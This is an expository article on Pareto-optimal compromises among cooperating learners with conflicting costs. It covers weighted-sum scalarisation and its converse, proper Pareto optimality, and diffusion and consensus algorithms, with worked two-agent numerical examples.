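# Pareto-optimal compromises among cooperating learners with conflicting objectives: the weighted-sum method and its limits

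## Agents with different costs and the idea of a Pareto-optimal compromise

Multi-objective optimisation is the branch of applied mathematics that studies decisions with more than one aim. In one form of the problem, several agents, each with its own goal, must settle on a single decision that applies to all of them. Usually no decision is best for everyone, so the agents need a compromise. The usual minimum standard for a good compromise is that no change to it can benefit one agent without making another worse off. The standard is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, although Miettinen (1994), in *On the Methodology of Multiobjective Optimization with Applications*, traces the definition to Francis Edgeworth in 1881 and credits Pareto with developing it further in 1896.

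There are N agents, numbered k = 1 to N. An agent may be a sensor, a computer or a program that acts for an institution. Each agent has its own cost function, computes gradients of that function and exchanges estimates with its neighbours in a network. The shared decision w is a list of numbers, such as the parameters of a statistical model or the amounts to invest in a range of assets. The individual cost J_k(w) is a number that measures how badly w serves agent k. An agent with something to maximise, such as profit, can minimise its negative. The most common way to settle on one w is to multiply each cost by a positive weight and minimise the sum, which a network can do without a central computer.

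### Common and conflicting minimisers

Agents don't need to compromise when a single w minimises every individual cost J_k. *Diffusion Adaptation Strategies for Distributed Optimization and Learning over Networks* (Chen and Sayed, 2011) studies this case. Its examples include sensors that track a target or search for the source of a chemical leak, animals that forage as a group, and machines that learn from data with the same underlying distribution. The shared minimiser also minimises any sum of the costs with positive weights, and an agent with perfect data could find it alone.

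Real agents have noisy data, and cooperation can make their estimates more accurate without changing the target. If ten sensors measure the same position with independent errors of equal variance, the average of their readings has a tenth of the variance of a single reading. *On the Learning Behavior of Adaptive Networks* (2013) reports that cooperating agents came close to the accuracy of a centralised method in a simulated network where noise levels differed from agent to agent.

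Boyd and Vandenberghe note in *Convex Optimization* that noncompeting objectives are uncommon. *Distributed Pareto Optimization via Diffusion Strategies* (Chen and Sayed, 2012) accordingly considers costs with different minimisers. Better data cannot remove this conflict, because the agents' best decisions differ even when each agent knows its own exactly.

Their example is a portfolio. Ten agents choose how much to invest in each of five assets, and none of them sees the whole problem. Three observe the returns, and their cost is the negative of the portfolio's expected return. Four observe only how the returns fluctuate around their mean, and their cost is the variance of the portfolio's return. Two know tax rules, and the last knows how much money is available. Without the budget limit, the first group's cost would keep falling as the investment grew, while the second group's cost is lowest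 at zero investment. A single investor would care about both return and risk, but the network assigns each concern to the agents whose data bear on it, so their costs conflict.

Hospitals that train a model together can have conflicting objectives because their patients differ. Suppose several hospitals train one model to predict which patients will need readmission. The decision w holds the model's parameters, and J_k(w) is the average prediction error on the patients of hospital k. If one hospital treats mostly children and another mostly elderly people, the parameters that suit the first may not suit the second. The natural technique here is federated learning, in which participants train a model together while their data stay where they are. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, list it among the problems in which each participant's performance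 can count as a separate objective. *FedCARE* (2026), a federated framework for healthcare, instead averages each objective over the participants that share it, so its method has to resolve conflicts between objectives rather than between hospitals.

The hospitals may also not need a shared decision at all. *Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) criticises methods that aim at a single compromise for coping badly with participants whose preferences differ. This criticism is strong where each hospital could run its own model, but much weaker where only one decision is possible, as when the firm holds a single portfolio.

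### Gradients and convex costs

How easily agents can find a compromise depends on the shape of their costs. The gradient of a cost at w is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each number in w. It points in the direction in which the cost rises fastest, so a small enough step in the opposite direction lowers the cost. A stationary point is a decision at which the gradient is zero, but it need not be a minimum. The function x³ − 3x, one of Boyd and Vandenberghe's examples, has the derivative 3x² − 3, so its stationary points are x = −1 and x = 1. The first is a local maximum. The second is a local minimum but not a global one, because the function equals −2 there and −18 at x = −3, and it decreases without limit as x decreases further.

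Convex costs exclude such traps. A cost J is convex if, for any two decisions x and y and any β between 0 and 1,

J(βx + (1 − β)y) ≤ βJ(x) + (1 − β)J(y).

The graph of J never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. MIT's *The special case of convex functions* suggests picturing a bowl. Every stationary point of a convex cost is a global minimum, so an algorithm that reaches a point with zero gradient has minimized the cost.

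Two stronger conditions matter as well. A cost is strictly convex if the graph lies strictly below the line everywhere between the two points, and such a cost has at most one minimiser. It is strongly convex if it also curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Formally, some number λ > 0 must satisfy

J(x + y) ≥ J(x) + yᵀ∇J(x) + (λ/2)‖y‖²

for all x and y, where yᵀ∇J(x) is the change that the gradient at x predicts for a step y, and ‖y‖ is the length of the step. The cost w² meets this condition with λ = 2, because (x + y)² equals x² + 2xy + y² exactly. The cost w⁴ is strictly convex but too flat near zero to be strongly convex. The expected return in the portfolio is a straight line, hence convex with no curvature at all. For costs that lack strong convexity, Chen and Sayed suggest adding a small multiple of ‖w‖², which supplies the missing curvature at the price of a slightly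 different problem.

### Dominated and Pareto-optimal decisions

One decision dominates another if it is no worse for any agent and better for at least one. If it is better for every agent, it strictly dominates the other decision. A decision is Pareto optimal if no other decision dominates it, and weakly Pareto optimal if no other decision strictly dominates it.

Suppose two agents choose among decisions a, b and c, with cost pairs (1, 5), (1, 3) and (2, 2). No decision gives agent 1 a cost below 1, so none strictly dominates a, and a is weakly Pareto optimal. But b dominates a, since it lowers agent 2's cost from 5 to 3 and leaves agent 1's unchanged. Only b and c are Pareto optimal.

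Pareto optimality and weak Pareto optimality are equivalent when every agent's cost is strictly convex and the set of available decisions is convex. If v dominates w, each agent's cost at the midpoint between v and w is strictly below the average of its costs at those two decisions, which is at most its cost at w. The midpoint is therefore strictly better than w for every agent, so w is not weakly Pareto optimal.

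The achievable set is the set of all cost vectors (J_1(w), ..., J_N(w)) that some decision w produces. For two agents, we can plot it with J_1 on the horizontal axis and J_2 on the vertical. If the agents have a common minimiser, one point in the set is both furthest left and lowest. Otherwise, the set has a lower-left edge along which one cost falls only while the other rises. This edge is the tradeoff curve, which consists of the cost vectors of the Pareto-optimal decisions. Much of the literature calls it the Pareto front, and for three agents it is generally a surface.

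### A convex example with two agents

Let w be a single number and let two agents have the costs

J_1(w) = w² and J_2(w) = (w − 4)².

Each agent's cost is the squared distance from its minimiser, which is 0 for agent 1 and 4 for agent 2. Both costs are strongly convex.

The Pareto-optimal decisions are exactly those from 0 to 4. Any negative w is further than 0 from both minimisers, so 0 strictly dominates it. Likewise, 4 strictly dominates any w above 4. If w is between 0 and 4, inclusive, decreasing it raises J_2 because it moves further from 4, and increasing it raises J_1 because it moves further from 0. Any change therefore raises one agent's cost, so nothing dominates w.

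The gradients lead to the same answer. They are 2w for agent 1 and 2(w − 4) for agent 2. When w is below 0 both are negative, and when w is above 4 both are positive, so one small step lowers both costs. From 0 to 4 no step lowers both, because the gradients have opposite signs or one of them is zero. A decision is called Pareto stationary if no direction lowers every cost at once, to first order. According to *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026), every Pareto-optimal decision is Pareto stationary, and the converse holds for strictly convex costs. Without convexity, a Pareto-stationary decision may be a poor one. *FedCARE* still adopts Pareto stationarity as its practical goal, on the grounds that finding a Pareto-optimal decision is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

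The whole-number decisions produce these costs:

| Decision w | J_1(w) | J_2(w) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 |

The tradeoff curve starts at (0, 16), drops steeply, passes through (4, 4) and flattens out towards (16, 0). It bends towards the origin and runs well below the straight line between its ends, which passes through (8, 8). The first step, from w = 0 to w = 1, raises agent 1's cost by 1 and lowers agent 2's by 7. The next raises agent 1's cost by 3 and lowers agent 2's by 5. After (4, 4) the pattern reverses, and the last step raises agent 1's cost by 7 and lowers agent 2's by only 1.

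Because w is a single number, the achievable set in this example is a curve, which extends past both ends of the tradeoff curve. At w = −1 the costs are (1, 25), directly above the point (1, 9) for w = 1. Agent 1 is equally well off at both decisions, but agent 2 is much worse off at w = −1. When w contains more than one number, the achievable set usually has an interior, and the tradeoff curve is part of its boundary.

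### What Pareto optimality leaves open

A Pareto-optimal decision is rarely unique, and the example has infinitely many. Miettinen points out that they are all equally good mathematically, but they are not equally good for the agents. The decision w = 0 is Pareto optimal even though agent 1 gives up nothing and agent 2 bears a cost of 16. Pareto optimality therefore does not measure fairness, which needs separate criteria.

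A Pareto-optimal decision also need not be better for every agent than a decision that is not Pareto optimal. At w = 5 the costs are (25, 1). Both w = 3 and w = 4 dominate that decision, but w = 0, which is also Pareto optimal, does not, because moving from 5 to 0 would raise agent 2's cost by 15. Pareto optimality guarantees only that no agent's cost can be reduced without raising another's.

Some Pareto-optimal decisions can also seem unreasonable, because a tiny loss to one agent would bring a much larger gain to another. If the agents move from w = 0 to w = 0.01, agent 1's cost rises by 0.0001 and agent 2's falls by 0.0799, about 800 times as much. For smaller steps, the ratio grows without limit. Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker pointed out such cases in 1951, and later authors reserved the term properly Pareto optimal for decisions at which the ratio of one agent's gain to another's loss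 stays bounded. In the example, all the Pareto-optimal decisions are properly Pareto optimal except the end points, 0 and 4.

Agents may also refuse to take part if their cost exceeds some limit. Suppose agent 1 accepts a cost of at most 2 and agent 2 a cost of at most 5. The first limit requires w to be at most about 1.41 and the second requires it to be at least about 1.76, so no decision, Pareto optimal or not, satisfies both.

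Pareto optimality does not settle these matters, partly because it never compares one agent's cost with another's. If agent 2 restates its cost in cents instead of euros, J_2 becomes a hundred times larger and the same decisions remain Pareto optimal. This is convenient when the costs have no common unit, as with prediction errors at one hospital and waiting times at another. It also means that choosing a single point on the curve requires information that the costs do not contain. Miettinen assigns that choice to a decision maker, a person or group with preferences among the outcomes. When a network minimises a weighted sum, no decision maker takes part in the calculation, and the weights determine the point.

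## Why minimising a weighted sum gives a Pareto-optimal decision, and when the reverse holds

A weighted sum turns the N individual costs into one. Each agent k has a weight π_k, and the agents look for the decision that minimises

π_1 J_1(w) + π_2 J_2(w) + ... + π_N J_N(w).

Only the ratios between the weights matter. Multiplying them all by the same positive number rescales the sum without moving its minimiser, so we can let the weights add up to one.

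Minimising a weighted sum of the objectives is called weighted-sum scalarisation. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026), in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, credit the method to Zadeh's control engineering note *Optimality and non-scalar-valued performance criteria* (1963). Boyd and Vandenberghe explain it in section 4.7 of their textbook *Convex Optimization*.

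### Positive weights

If every weight is positive and w* minimises the weighted sum over all available decisions, then w* is Pareto optimal.

To prove it, suppose that some decision v dominates w*. Then J_k(v) ≤ J_k(w*) for every agent k, and the inequality is strict for at least one of them. Multiply each inequality by π_k and add them up. Because every weight is positive, the strict inequality stays strict, and

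π_1 J_1(v) + ... + π_N J_N(v) < π_1 J_1(w*) + ... + π_N J_N(w*).

So v has a smaller weighted sum than w*, which is impossible if w* is a minimiser.

In the running example, with J_1(w) = w² and J_2(w) = (w − 4)², the decision w = 3 dominates w = 5. Moving from 5 to 3 lowers the weighted sum by 16π_1, so no positive weights can make 5 a minimiser. With weights of 1/2 each, the sum equals (w − 2)² + 4, which is minimised at w = 2, where both objectives equal 4.

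The proof does not use convexity, gradients or continuity, so it also covers a finite list of decisions. The decisions a, b and c from earlier have cost pairs (1, 5), (1, 3) and (2, 2). With weights of 1/2 each, their sums are 3, 2 and 2, so b and c both minimise the sum and are both Pareto optimal, although the agents still need a way to choose between them. Decision a never minimises the sum when both weights are positive, because the sum for b is always lower by 2π_2.

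The theorem does not guarantee that a minimiser exists. If J_1(w) = w and J_2(w) = −w, every decision is Pareto optimal, but the weighted sum is (π_1 − π_2)w, which falls without limit in one direction unless the weights are equal. Chen and Sayed avoid this problem by assuming that the weighted sum is strongly convex for each choice of positive weights, so it has exactly one minimiser. They also replace constraints with barrier functions, terms added to an agent's cost that penalise decisions that violate them, so the theorem applies to the altered costs rather than the original ones.

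### Global minimisers and near misses

The minimiser has to be global. Suppose two agents both have the cost w³ − 3w, the earlier example of a function with a local minimum, and can choose any w from −3 upwards. The weighted sum is then the same function whatever the weights. Gradient descent with small steps from w = 2 stops at the local minimum w = 1. Both agents would be better off at w = −3, so w = 1 is not even weakly Pareto optimal.

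A weaker guarantee holds locally. Geoffrion (1967), in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, considers decisions where a positively weighted sum has zero gradient and curves upward in every direction if the objectives are costs, or downward if they are rewards. No nearby decision dominates such a decision, but a distant one may.

This limit matters for cooperative learning with neural networks, whose costs are usually not convex. *Bi-HYCO* (Biccari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fits two models to the same physical system, a numerical solver for the physical equations and a neural network, each with its own cost. When the two models share their data, the algorithm minimises a weighted sum of the costs by updating one model at a time. Under certain conditions it converges to a critical point, a generalised kind of stationary point, but Biccari and colleagues note that this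 does not imply Pareto optimality. With convex costs this problem does not arise, because every stationary point of the weighted sum is a global minimum.

Even with convex costs, an algorithm usually stops near the minimiser rather than exactly at it. Suppose that the weights add up to one and that the weighted sum at w is within ε of its minimum. Then no other decision can lower every agent's cost by more than ε, or lower agent k's cost by more than ε/π_k without raising someone else's, because the weighted sum would then drop below its minimum. The second bound is weaker for agents with small weights. If ε = 0.01, it is 0.02 for an agent with weight 0.5 but 10 for an agent with weight 0.001.

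### Zero weights

If some but not all of the weights are zero, a minimiser of the weighted sum is guaranteed to be weakly Pareto optimal, but it may not be Pareto optimal. A decision that was strictly better for every agent would lower the sum, so none can exist. However, a decision that benefited only agents with zero weight and left the others unaffected would not change the sum, so minimising the sum does not rule it out.

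Let J_1(w) be zero for w between −1 and 1 and equal to (|w| − 1)² outside that interval, and let J_2(w) = (w − 4)² as before. With weights (1, 0) the sum is simply J_1, so every w from −1 to 1 minimises it. Agent 2's cost differs widely across these decisions:

| Decision w | J_1(w) | J_2(w) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 25 |
| 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 0 | 9 |

The decision w = 1 dominates every other decision in the interval, so it is the only Pareto-optimal one. Grasmair (2024), in *Multicriteria Optimisation, a Primer*, gives a more extreme case, in which J_1 is zero everywhere. With weights (1, 0), every decision then minimises the weighted sum, however bad it is for agent 2.

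Any positive weight on agent 2 removes the ambiguity. If the weights in the example above are positive and add up to one, the minimiser is w = 1 + 3π_2. Setting π_2 = 0.01 gives w = 1.03, and as π_2 shrinks towards zero the minimiser approaches 1, the only Pareto-optimal decision in the interval.

If the weighted sum has only one minimiser, that minimiser is Pareto optimal even when some weights are zero. Any decision that dominated it would have a weighted sum no larger, and would therefore be a second minimiser. When all the costs are convex, one strictly convex cost with a positive weight guarantees that there is at most one minimiser. For instance, with the costs w² and (w − 4)², weights of (1, 0) select only w = 0, which is Pareto optimal.

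If there are several minimisers, a second calculation can find a Pareto-optimal decision. Miettinen describes one that minimises the unweighted sum of the costs without letting any agent's cost rise above its current level. Starting from w = 0 in the table, the conditions J_1 ≤ 0 and J_2 ≤ 16 leave only the decisions from 0 to 1, and w = 1 has the smallest sum. The result must be Pareto optimal, because any decision that dominated it would also meet the conditions and, since every cost counts equally in the sum, would have a smaller sum. Miettinen warns that this second step takes a great deal of computation in some practical problems.

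### When every Pareto-optimal decision minimises some weighted sum

The converse of the theorem does not always hold, because some problems have Pareto-optimal decisions, called unsupported, that no choice of weights can reach. It does hold under a condition on the shape of the achievable set.

The condition is that the achievable set becomes convex once we add every cost vector that is no better for any agent than some achievable one. With two agents, this fills in everything above and to the right of the achievable points. A set is convex if it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points.

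The enlargement matters even in a case as simple as the running example. The achievable set there is not convex, because it contains (0, 16) and (16, 0) but not their midpoint (8, 8). The enlarged set is convex, and it contains (8, 8) because that point is worse for both agents than the achievable point (4, 4).

Conversely, De Weer and colleagues state that if the enlarged set is convex, every weakly Pareto-optimal decision minimises a weighted sum whose weights are non-negative and add up to one. This includes every Pareto-optimal decision, since those are also weakly Pareto optimal.

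Let w* be Pareto optimal with cost vector z*, and let B be the set of all cost vectors that are strictly lower than z* for every agent. In the two-agent plot, B is the region below and to the left of z*. B cannot overlap the enlarged set, because if they shared a point, some achievable vector would be strictly better than z* for everyone. Both sets are convex, and two convex sets that do not overlap can always be separated by a straight line or, with more than two agents, by a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

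We can write the line as π_1 z_1 + π_2 z_2 = c, with the enlarged set on the side where the left-hand side is at least c. Neither coefficient can be negative. If π_1 were negative, increasing z_1 would keep the point in the enlarged set but eventually bring the left-hand side below c. The coefficients can therefore serve as weights. The line passes through z* because z* belongs to the enlarged set and B comes arbitrarily close to it. The weighted sum therefore equals c at w* and is at least c at every other decision, so w* minimises it. Mathematicians call such a line a supporting line because it touches the set without cutting through it. According to Miettinen, Zadeh's note was among the works that used such separation to derive optimality conditions for convex problems.

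The decision w = 1 has costs (1, 9), and the supporting line there is 3z_1 + z_2 = 12. The corresponding weighted sum, 3w² + (w − 4)², equals 4(w − 1)² + 12, so it is smallest only at w = 1, where it equals 12. Scaled to add up to one, the weights are 3/4 and 1/4.

Convex costs on a convex set of decisions are enough to make the enlarged set convex. Take two points u and v in the enlarged set. By definition there are decisions x and y whose costs are no higher than u and v respectively. Any mixture βx + (1 − β)y is also an available decision, because the set of decisions is convex. Because each cost is convex, agent k's cost at the mixture is at most

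βJ_k(x) + (1 − β)J_k(y) ≤ βu_k + (1 − β)v_k.

The mixture of u and v is therefore no better for any agent than an achievable vector, so it belongs to the enlarged set.

The reverse can hold even when the costs are not convex. Suppose the agents in the running example choose a number s and set the shared decision to w = s³. Agent 2's cost becomes (s³ − 4)², which is not convex in s. But s³ takes every value that w could take, so the achievable set is unchanged and every Pareto-optimal decision still minimises some weighted sum.

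### Finding the weights from the gradients

Grasmair gives a different proof of the converse for convex, differentiable costs and unconstrained decisions. The proof relies on Gordan's theorem. For any vectors g_1, ..., g_N, either some direction p has a negative inner product with all of them, or some non-negative weights that add up to one make their weighted sum zero, but never both.

Let the vectors be the agents' gradients at a Pareto-optimal decision. Every Pareto-optimal decision is Pareto stationary, so the direction p cannot exist. The weights therefore exist, and the gradient of the weighted sum is zero. Because the sum is convex, the decision is a global minimiser. In the running example, the gradients at w = 1 are 2 and −6, and weights of 3/4 and 1/4 make their weighted sum zero. The supporting line gives the same weights.

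The weights in Gordan's theorem come from an auxiliary minimisation. Consider the function

ln(exp(g_1ᵀp) + ... + exp(g_Nᵀp)) + (ε/2)‖p‖²

for a small positive ε. At its minimiser p, the derivative is zero, which means that a weighted sum of the vectors g_k equals −εp. Each weight is that vector's share of the sum of exponentials, so the weights are positive and add up to one. If no direction has a negative inner product with every vector, at least one exponential is always 1 or more, and the logarithm is never negative. The whole function equals ln N at p = 0, so at the minimiser (ε/2)‖p‖² is at most ln N. It follows that the length of εp is at most √(2ε ln N), which goes to zero as ε does. The weights stay between 0 and 1, so they have a limit along some sequence of shrinking ε, and with the limiting weights the vectors cancel exactly.

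Without convexity, a Pareto-optimal decision is still a stationary point of some weighted sum of the objectives, but it may not be a minimum of that sum.

Even when the converse holds, a Pareto-optimal decision may not be the only minimiser of its weighted sum. If the agents' costs are the distances |w| and |w − 4|, equal weights of 1/2 give a sum of 2 at every decision from 0 to 4, so all of these decisions are minimisers. Strictly convex costs rule out such ties. Grasmair shows that the Pareto-optimal decisions are then exactly the minimisers of weighted sums with non-negative weights.

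### End points and proper Pareto optimality

The forward theorem requires positive weights, but the converse guarantees only non-negative ones. This is why Boyd and Vandenberghe write in their lecture slides *Convex optimization problems* that varying positive weights gives "(almost) all" Pareto-optimal points of a convex problem.

The decision w = 0 in the running example is one of the exceptions. The gradients there are 0 for agent 1 and −8 for agent 2, so the gradient of the weighted sum is −8π_2, which is zero only if π_2 = 0. For a step from 0 to a small positive w, the ratio of agent 2's gain to agent 1's loss is 8/w − 1, and the step lowers the weighted sum whenever this ratio exceeds π_1/π_2. Even if agent 1's weight is a thousand times agent 2's, a small enough step lowers the sum, and the minimiser is w = 4/1001, or about 0.004.

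Geoffrion's paper, which appeared as a journal article in 1968, introduced the exact definition of proper Pareto optimality, which excludes such points. Geoffrion wrote it for quantities to maximise. For costs, a decision w* is properly Pareto optimal if it is Pareto optimal and there is a number M > 0 with the following property. Whenever some decision w lowers agent i's cost, there is an agent j whose cost rises and

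J_i(w*) − J_i(w) ≤ M (J_j(w) − J_j(w*)).

If one agent gains, at least one other agent must lose at least 1/M times as much. The decision w = 0 violates this condition for every M.

Kuhn and Tucker's earlier definition used gradients to exclude decisions from which one agent could make a first-order gain while causing another only a second-order loss. At w = 0, agent 2's gain of about 8w is first-order and agent 1's loss of w² is second-order. But the definition fails to exclude some similar cases. Geoffrion's example, restated for minimisation, is J_1(w) = −w² and J_2(w) = w³ with w at least 0. Both gradients are zero at w = 0, so the decision counts as proper under Kuhn and Tucker's definition. Yet a small step to w > 0 lowers J_1 by w² and raises J_2 by only w³, so the ratio of gain to loss is 1/w, which grows without limit as w approaches 0.

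Minimising a weighted sum with positive weights always gives a properly Pareto-optimal decision, with or without convexity. Geoffrion's proof gives an explicit bound, M = (N − 1) times the largest ratio between two weights. If agent i could gain more than M times what each other agent lost, then π_i times its gain would exceed (N − 1) times π_j times agent j's loss, for every other agent j. Adding these N − 1 inequalities shows that the weighted gain would exceed the total weighted loss, so the weighted sum would fall, which is impossible at a minimiser. For w = 1 in the running example, the weights 3/4 and 1/4 give M = 3. A small step of h above 1 lowers agent 2's cost by 6h − h² and raises agent 1's by 2h + h², so the ratio of gain to loss is just under 3.

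The reverse holds for convex costs on a convex set of decisions, where every properly Pareto-optimal decision minimises a weighted sum with strictly positive weights. To prove this, let w* be such a decision with bound M, and let i be any agent. We use N functions, which are J_i and, for each other agent j, J_i + M J_j. No decision can lower all N functions below their values at w*, since agent i would then gain more than M times what each other agent lost. The functions are convex, so by the converse theorem w* minimises a weighted sum of them, with nonnegative weights that we can scale to sum to 1. J_i appears in all N functions, so its coefficient in that sum is exactly 1, and the other costs have coefficients of at least zero. Adding these sums over all agents i gives a total that w* also minimises, in which every agent's cost has a coefficient of at least 1.

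The agents lose little by using only positive weights. Geoffrion shows that for continuous convex costs on a closed convex set, the cost vector of every improper decision is the limit of cost vectors of proper ones. For example, weights of 0.999 and 0.001 give w = 0.004 and costs of 0.000016 and about 15.97, close to the (0, 16) at the end point.

This closeness also shows that proper Pareto optimality guarantees little. The bound M for those weights is 999, so agent 2 may still have to give up a gain almost a thousand times as large as the loss it would cause agent 1. Miettinen remarks that a properly Pareto-optimal decision with very high or very low tradeoffs hardly differs in practice from a weakly Pareto-optimal one. Andrzej Wierzbicki's stricter variant fixes a number ε in advance and keeps the tradeoffs between ε and 1/ε.

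Proper Pareto optimality also depends on how the agents measure their costs. Changing the unit of a cost changes M but leaves it finite, so the same decisions remain proper. A nonlinear change can alter which decisions are proper. If the agents use the distances |w| and |w − 4| instead of the squared distances, each agent still ranks all decisions the same way, and the Pareto-optimal decisions are still those from 0 to 4. But a step from 0 to a small positive w now raises agent 1's cost by exactly as much as it lowers agent 2's. The end points become properly Pareto optimal and can be reached with equal weights. The case against w = 0 is therefore convincing only if the sizes of the costs are meaningful, as they are for money, and not if the costs merely rank the decisions.

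## How a network of agents reaches the compromise by exchanging estimates

No agent can minimise the weighted sum alone, because gradient descent on the sum needs every agent's gradient at the current decision, and agent k can compute only its own. In the running example, agent 1 has only the cost w², and agent 2 has only (w − 4)². If each follows its own gradient, agent 1 ends at 0 and agent 2 at 4, but the sum with equal weights is smallest at 2.

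A central computer could collect the gradients, average them and take one step for all the agents, but the calculation would depend on that computer and every agent's connection to it. The agents could instead pass a single estimate around a loop, each adding a step along its own gradient. Chen and Sayed object that finding a loop through all the agents is generally NP-hard, and that the failure of one agent or link breaks the loop. In the method they analyse, every agent keeps its own estimate of the compromise and improves it in rounds, using its own gradient and its neighbours' estimates.

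### Diffusion and consensus algorithms

Let w_k(i) be agent k's estimate after round i. The step-size μ_k sets how far agent k moves along its own gradient in one round. The share a_lk is the weight agent k gives neighbour l's estimate when it averages. Each agent's shares, including the one for its own estimate, are non-negative and add up to one, and its share for any other agent that is not a neighbour is zero. The combination matrix A contains all the shares, with agent k's shares in column k.

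In the adapt-then-combine algorithm, each agent takes a gradient step and then averages the results over its neighbourhood:

ψ_k(i) = w_k(i−1) − μ_k ∇J_k(w_k(i−1))

w_k(i) = a_1k ψ_1(i) + ... + a_Nk ψ_N(i)

The combine-then-adapt algorithm reverses the order:

φ_k(i) = a_1k w_1(i−1) + ... + a_Nk w_N(i−1)

w_k(i) = φ_k(i) − μ_k ∇J_k(φ_k(i))

Both are diffusion strategies, a name that refers to the way information spreads from neighbour to neighbour. The older consensus algorithm also averages first, but the agent then uses the gradient at its own previous estimate:

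w_k(i) = φ_k(i) − μ_k ∇J_k(w_k(i−1))

A consensus agent therefore starts its step at one point and uses the slope at another.

Both diffusion strategies alternate between averaging estimates and stepping towards each agent's own minimiser, and they differ only in which operation ends a round. Adapt-then-combine ends with averaging, so its agents' estimates are closer together than those of combine-then-adapt agents with the same shares and step-sizes.

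In all three algorithms the agents exchange only estimates, not their costs or data. The weights π_k don't appear in the formulas because Chen and Sayed multiply each cost by its weight in advance. The network then minimises the sum of these weighted costs. The example below uses equal weights, so the costs remain w² and (w − 4)² and the target is w = 2.

### Why the step-sizes stay constant

Many distributed algorithms use step-sizes that shrink towards zero. The survey *Distributed Consensus, Optimization, and Learning under Communication Constraints* (2026) reports that step-sizes proportional to 1/i lead the agents to the exact minimiser, whereas simple algorithms with constant step-sizes keep a permanent error. Chen and Sayed accept that error because a network can no longer learn once its step-sizes are almost zero.

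Suppose agent 2's minimiser moves from 4 to 6 after 10,000 rounds, so the best compromise moves from 2 to 3. If A is symmetric and the agents use the same step-size, the average of their estimates follows ordinary gradient descent. With a constant step-size of 0.01, the average covers 2% of the remaining distance in each round. It covers half the distance in 35 rounds and 99% in 228. With a step-size of 1/i in round i, it needs about 4,100 rounds to cover half the distance and 90,000 to cover 99%.

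Constant step-sizes also have an advantage when the problem stays fixed. *On the Learning Behavior of Adaptive Networks* notes that the error falls geometrically, by a roughly fixed proportion per round, until it reaches a small floor. With step-sizes of μ_0/i, the error keeps falling, but only in proportion to 1/i. If μ_0 is too small, convergence can be much slower than that, and if μ_0 is large, the error rises before it falls.

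### Averaging and gradient steps as operators

Chen and Sayed treat both diffusion strategies as special cases of a round with three steps:

φ_k = Σ_l a_1,lk w_l

ψ_k = φ_k − μ_k Σ_l c_lk ∇J_l(φ_k)

w_k = Σ_l a_2,lk ψ_l

The shares in the two averaging steps form the matrices A_1 and A_2. The numbers c_lk form a matrix C, which lets agents use their neighbours' gradients as well as their own. If C is the identity matrix, the agents exchange no gradients. Adapt-then-combine skips the averaging at the start, and combine-then-adapt skips the one at the end.

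If we write the estimates of all N agents as one long list, each step is an operator that turns one list into another. A round applies an averaging operator, a gradient operator and a second averaging operator. If the estimates converge, they converge to a fixed point, a list that a whole round leaves unchanged. Chen and Sayed prove that there is exactly one fixed point.

Their proof compares two different lists and measures the distance between them by the largest distance for any single agent. Averaging cannot increase this distance, because an average of several differences is never longer than the longest of them. The gradient step shrinks it if the step-size is in the right range. Suppose the agents exchange no gradients, and the curvature of J_k lies between λ_k,min > 0 and λ_k,max in every direction. One gradient step then multiplies the distance between agent k's two estimates by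 at most

γ_k = max(|1 − μ_k λ_k,min|, |1 − μ_k λ_k,max|),

which is below 1 whenever

0 < μ_k < 2/λ_k,max.

If every agent meets this bound, a whole round multiplies the distance between the lists by at most the largest γ_k, so the round is a contraction. By the Banach fixed-point theorem, it has exactly one fixed point, and repeated rounds converge to that point from any starting list.

In the example both costs have curvature 2, so the bound is μ < 1. With μ = 0.01, the distance to the fixed point shrinks by at least 2% per round. A step size within the bound can still give a poor compromise. With μ = 0.5, for example, one gradient step takes each agent to its own minimiser. If each agent then gives its own estimate a share of 0.9 and the other's 0.1, adapt-then-combine agents settle at 0.4 and 3.6.

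The proof assumes that curvature is bounded above everywhere and that the curvatures of the costs whose gradients an agent uses have a positive sum. Without gradient exchange, every individual cost must therefore be strongly convex, which rules out linear costs such as the negative expected return. *On the Learning Behavior of Adaptive Networks* requires only that a weighted sum of the costs be strongly convex, so some individual costs may be linear or even non-convex.

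### How far the agents settle from the compromise

Suppose the two agents in the example use adapt-then-combine with these shares of 0.9 and 0.1, exact gradients and μ = 0.01, and both start at the compromise, w = 2. The gradient there is 4 for agent 1 and −4 for agent 2, so the gradient step moves them to 1.96 and 2.04. Averaging brings them part of the way back, to 1.968 and 2.032. They move further apart in the next rounds, until averaging narrows the gap by as much as the gradient steps widen it.

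If d is the gap between the two estimates, the gradient step turns it into 0.98d + 0.08, and averaging keeps 80% of that. At the fixed point

d = 0.8(0.98d + 0.08),

so d = 0.064/0.216, or about 0.296. The average of the two estimates is exactly 2, and the agents settle at about 1.85 and 2.15. For other step-sizes, each agent's distance from 2 is 16μ/(1 + 8μ):

| Step-size μ | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Distance from 2 |
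|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.111 | 2.889 | 0.889 |
| 0.01 | 1.852 | 2.148 | 0.148 |
| 0.001 | 1.984 | 2.016 | 0.0159 |
| 0.0001 | 1.9984 | 2.0016 | 0.0016 |

Once μ is small, dividing it by ten divides the distance by almost ten.

Each agent's estimate is shifted towards its own minimiser. If both adopted agent 1's estimate of 1.85, agent 1's cost would be 3.43 and agent 2's 4.61, instead of 4 each. Either agent's estimate would still be Pareto-optimal, but at a different point on the tradeoff curve from the one that equal weights select.

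The other algorithms do slightly worse with the same numbers. Combine-then-adapt agents settle at 1.815 and 2.185, and consensus agents at 1.818 and 2.182. The shares matter much more than the choice of algorithm. Adapt-then-combine agents settle at 1.01 and 2.99 if each gives the other's estimate a share of only 0.01, and at exactly 2 if both use shares of 0.5.

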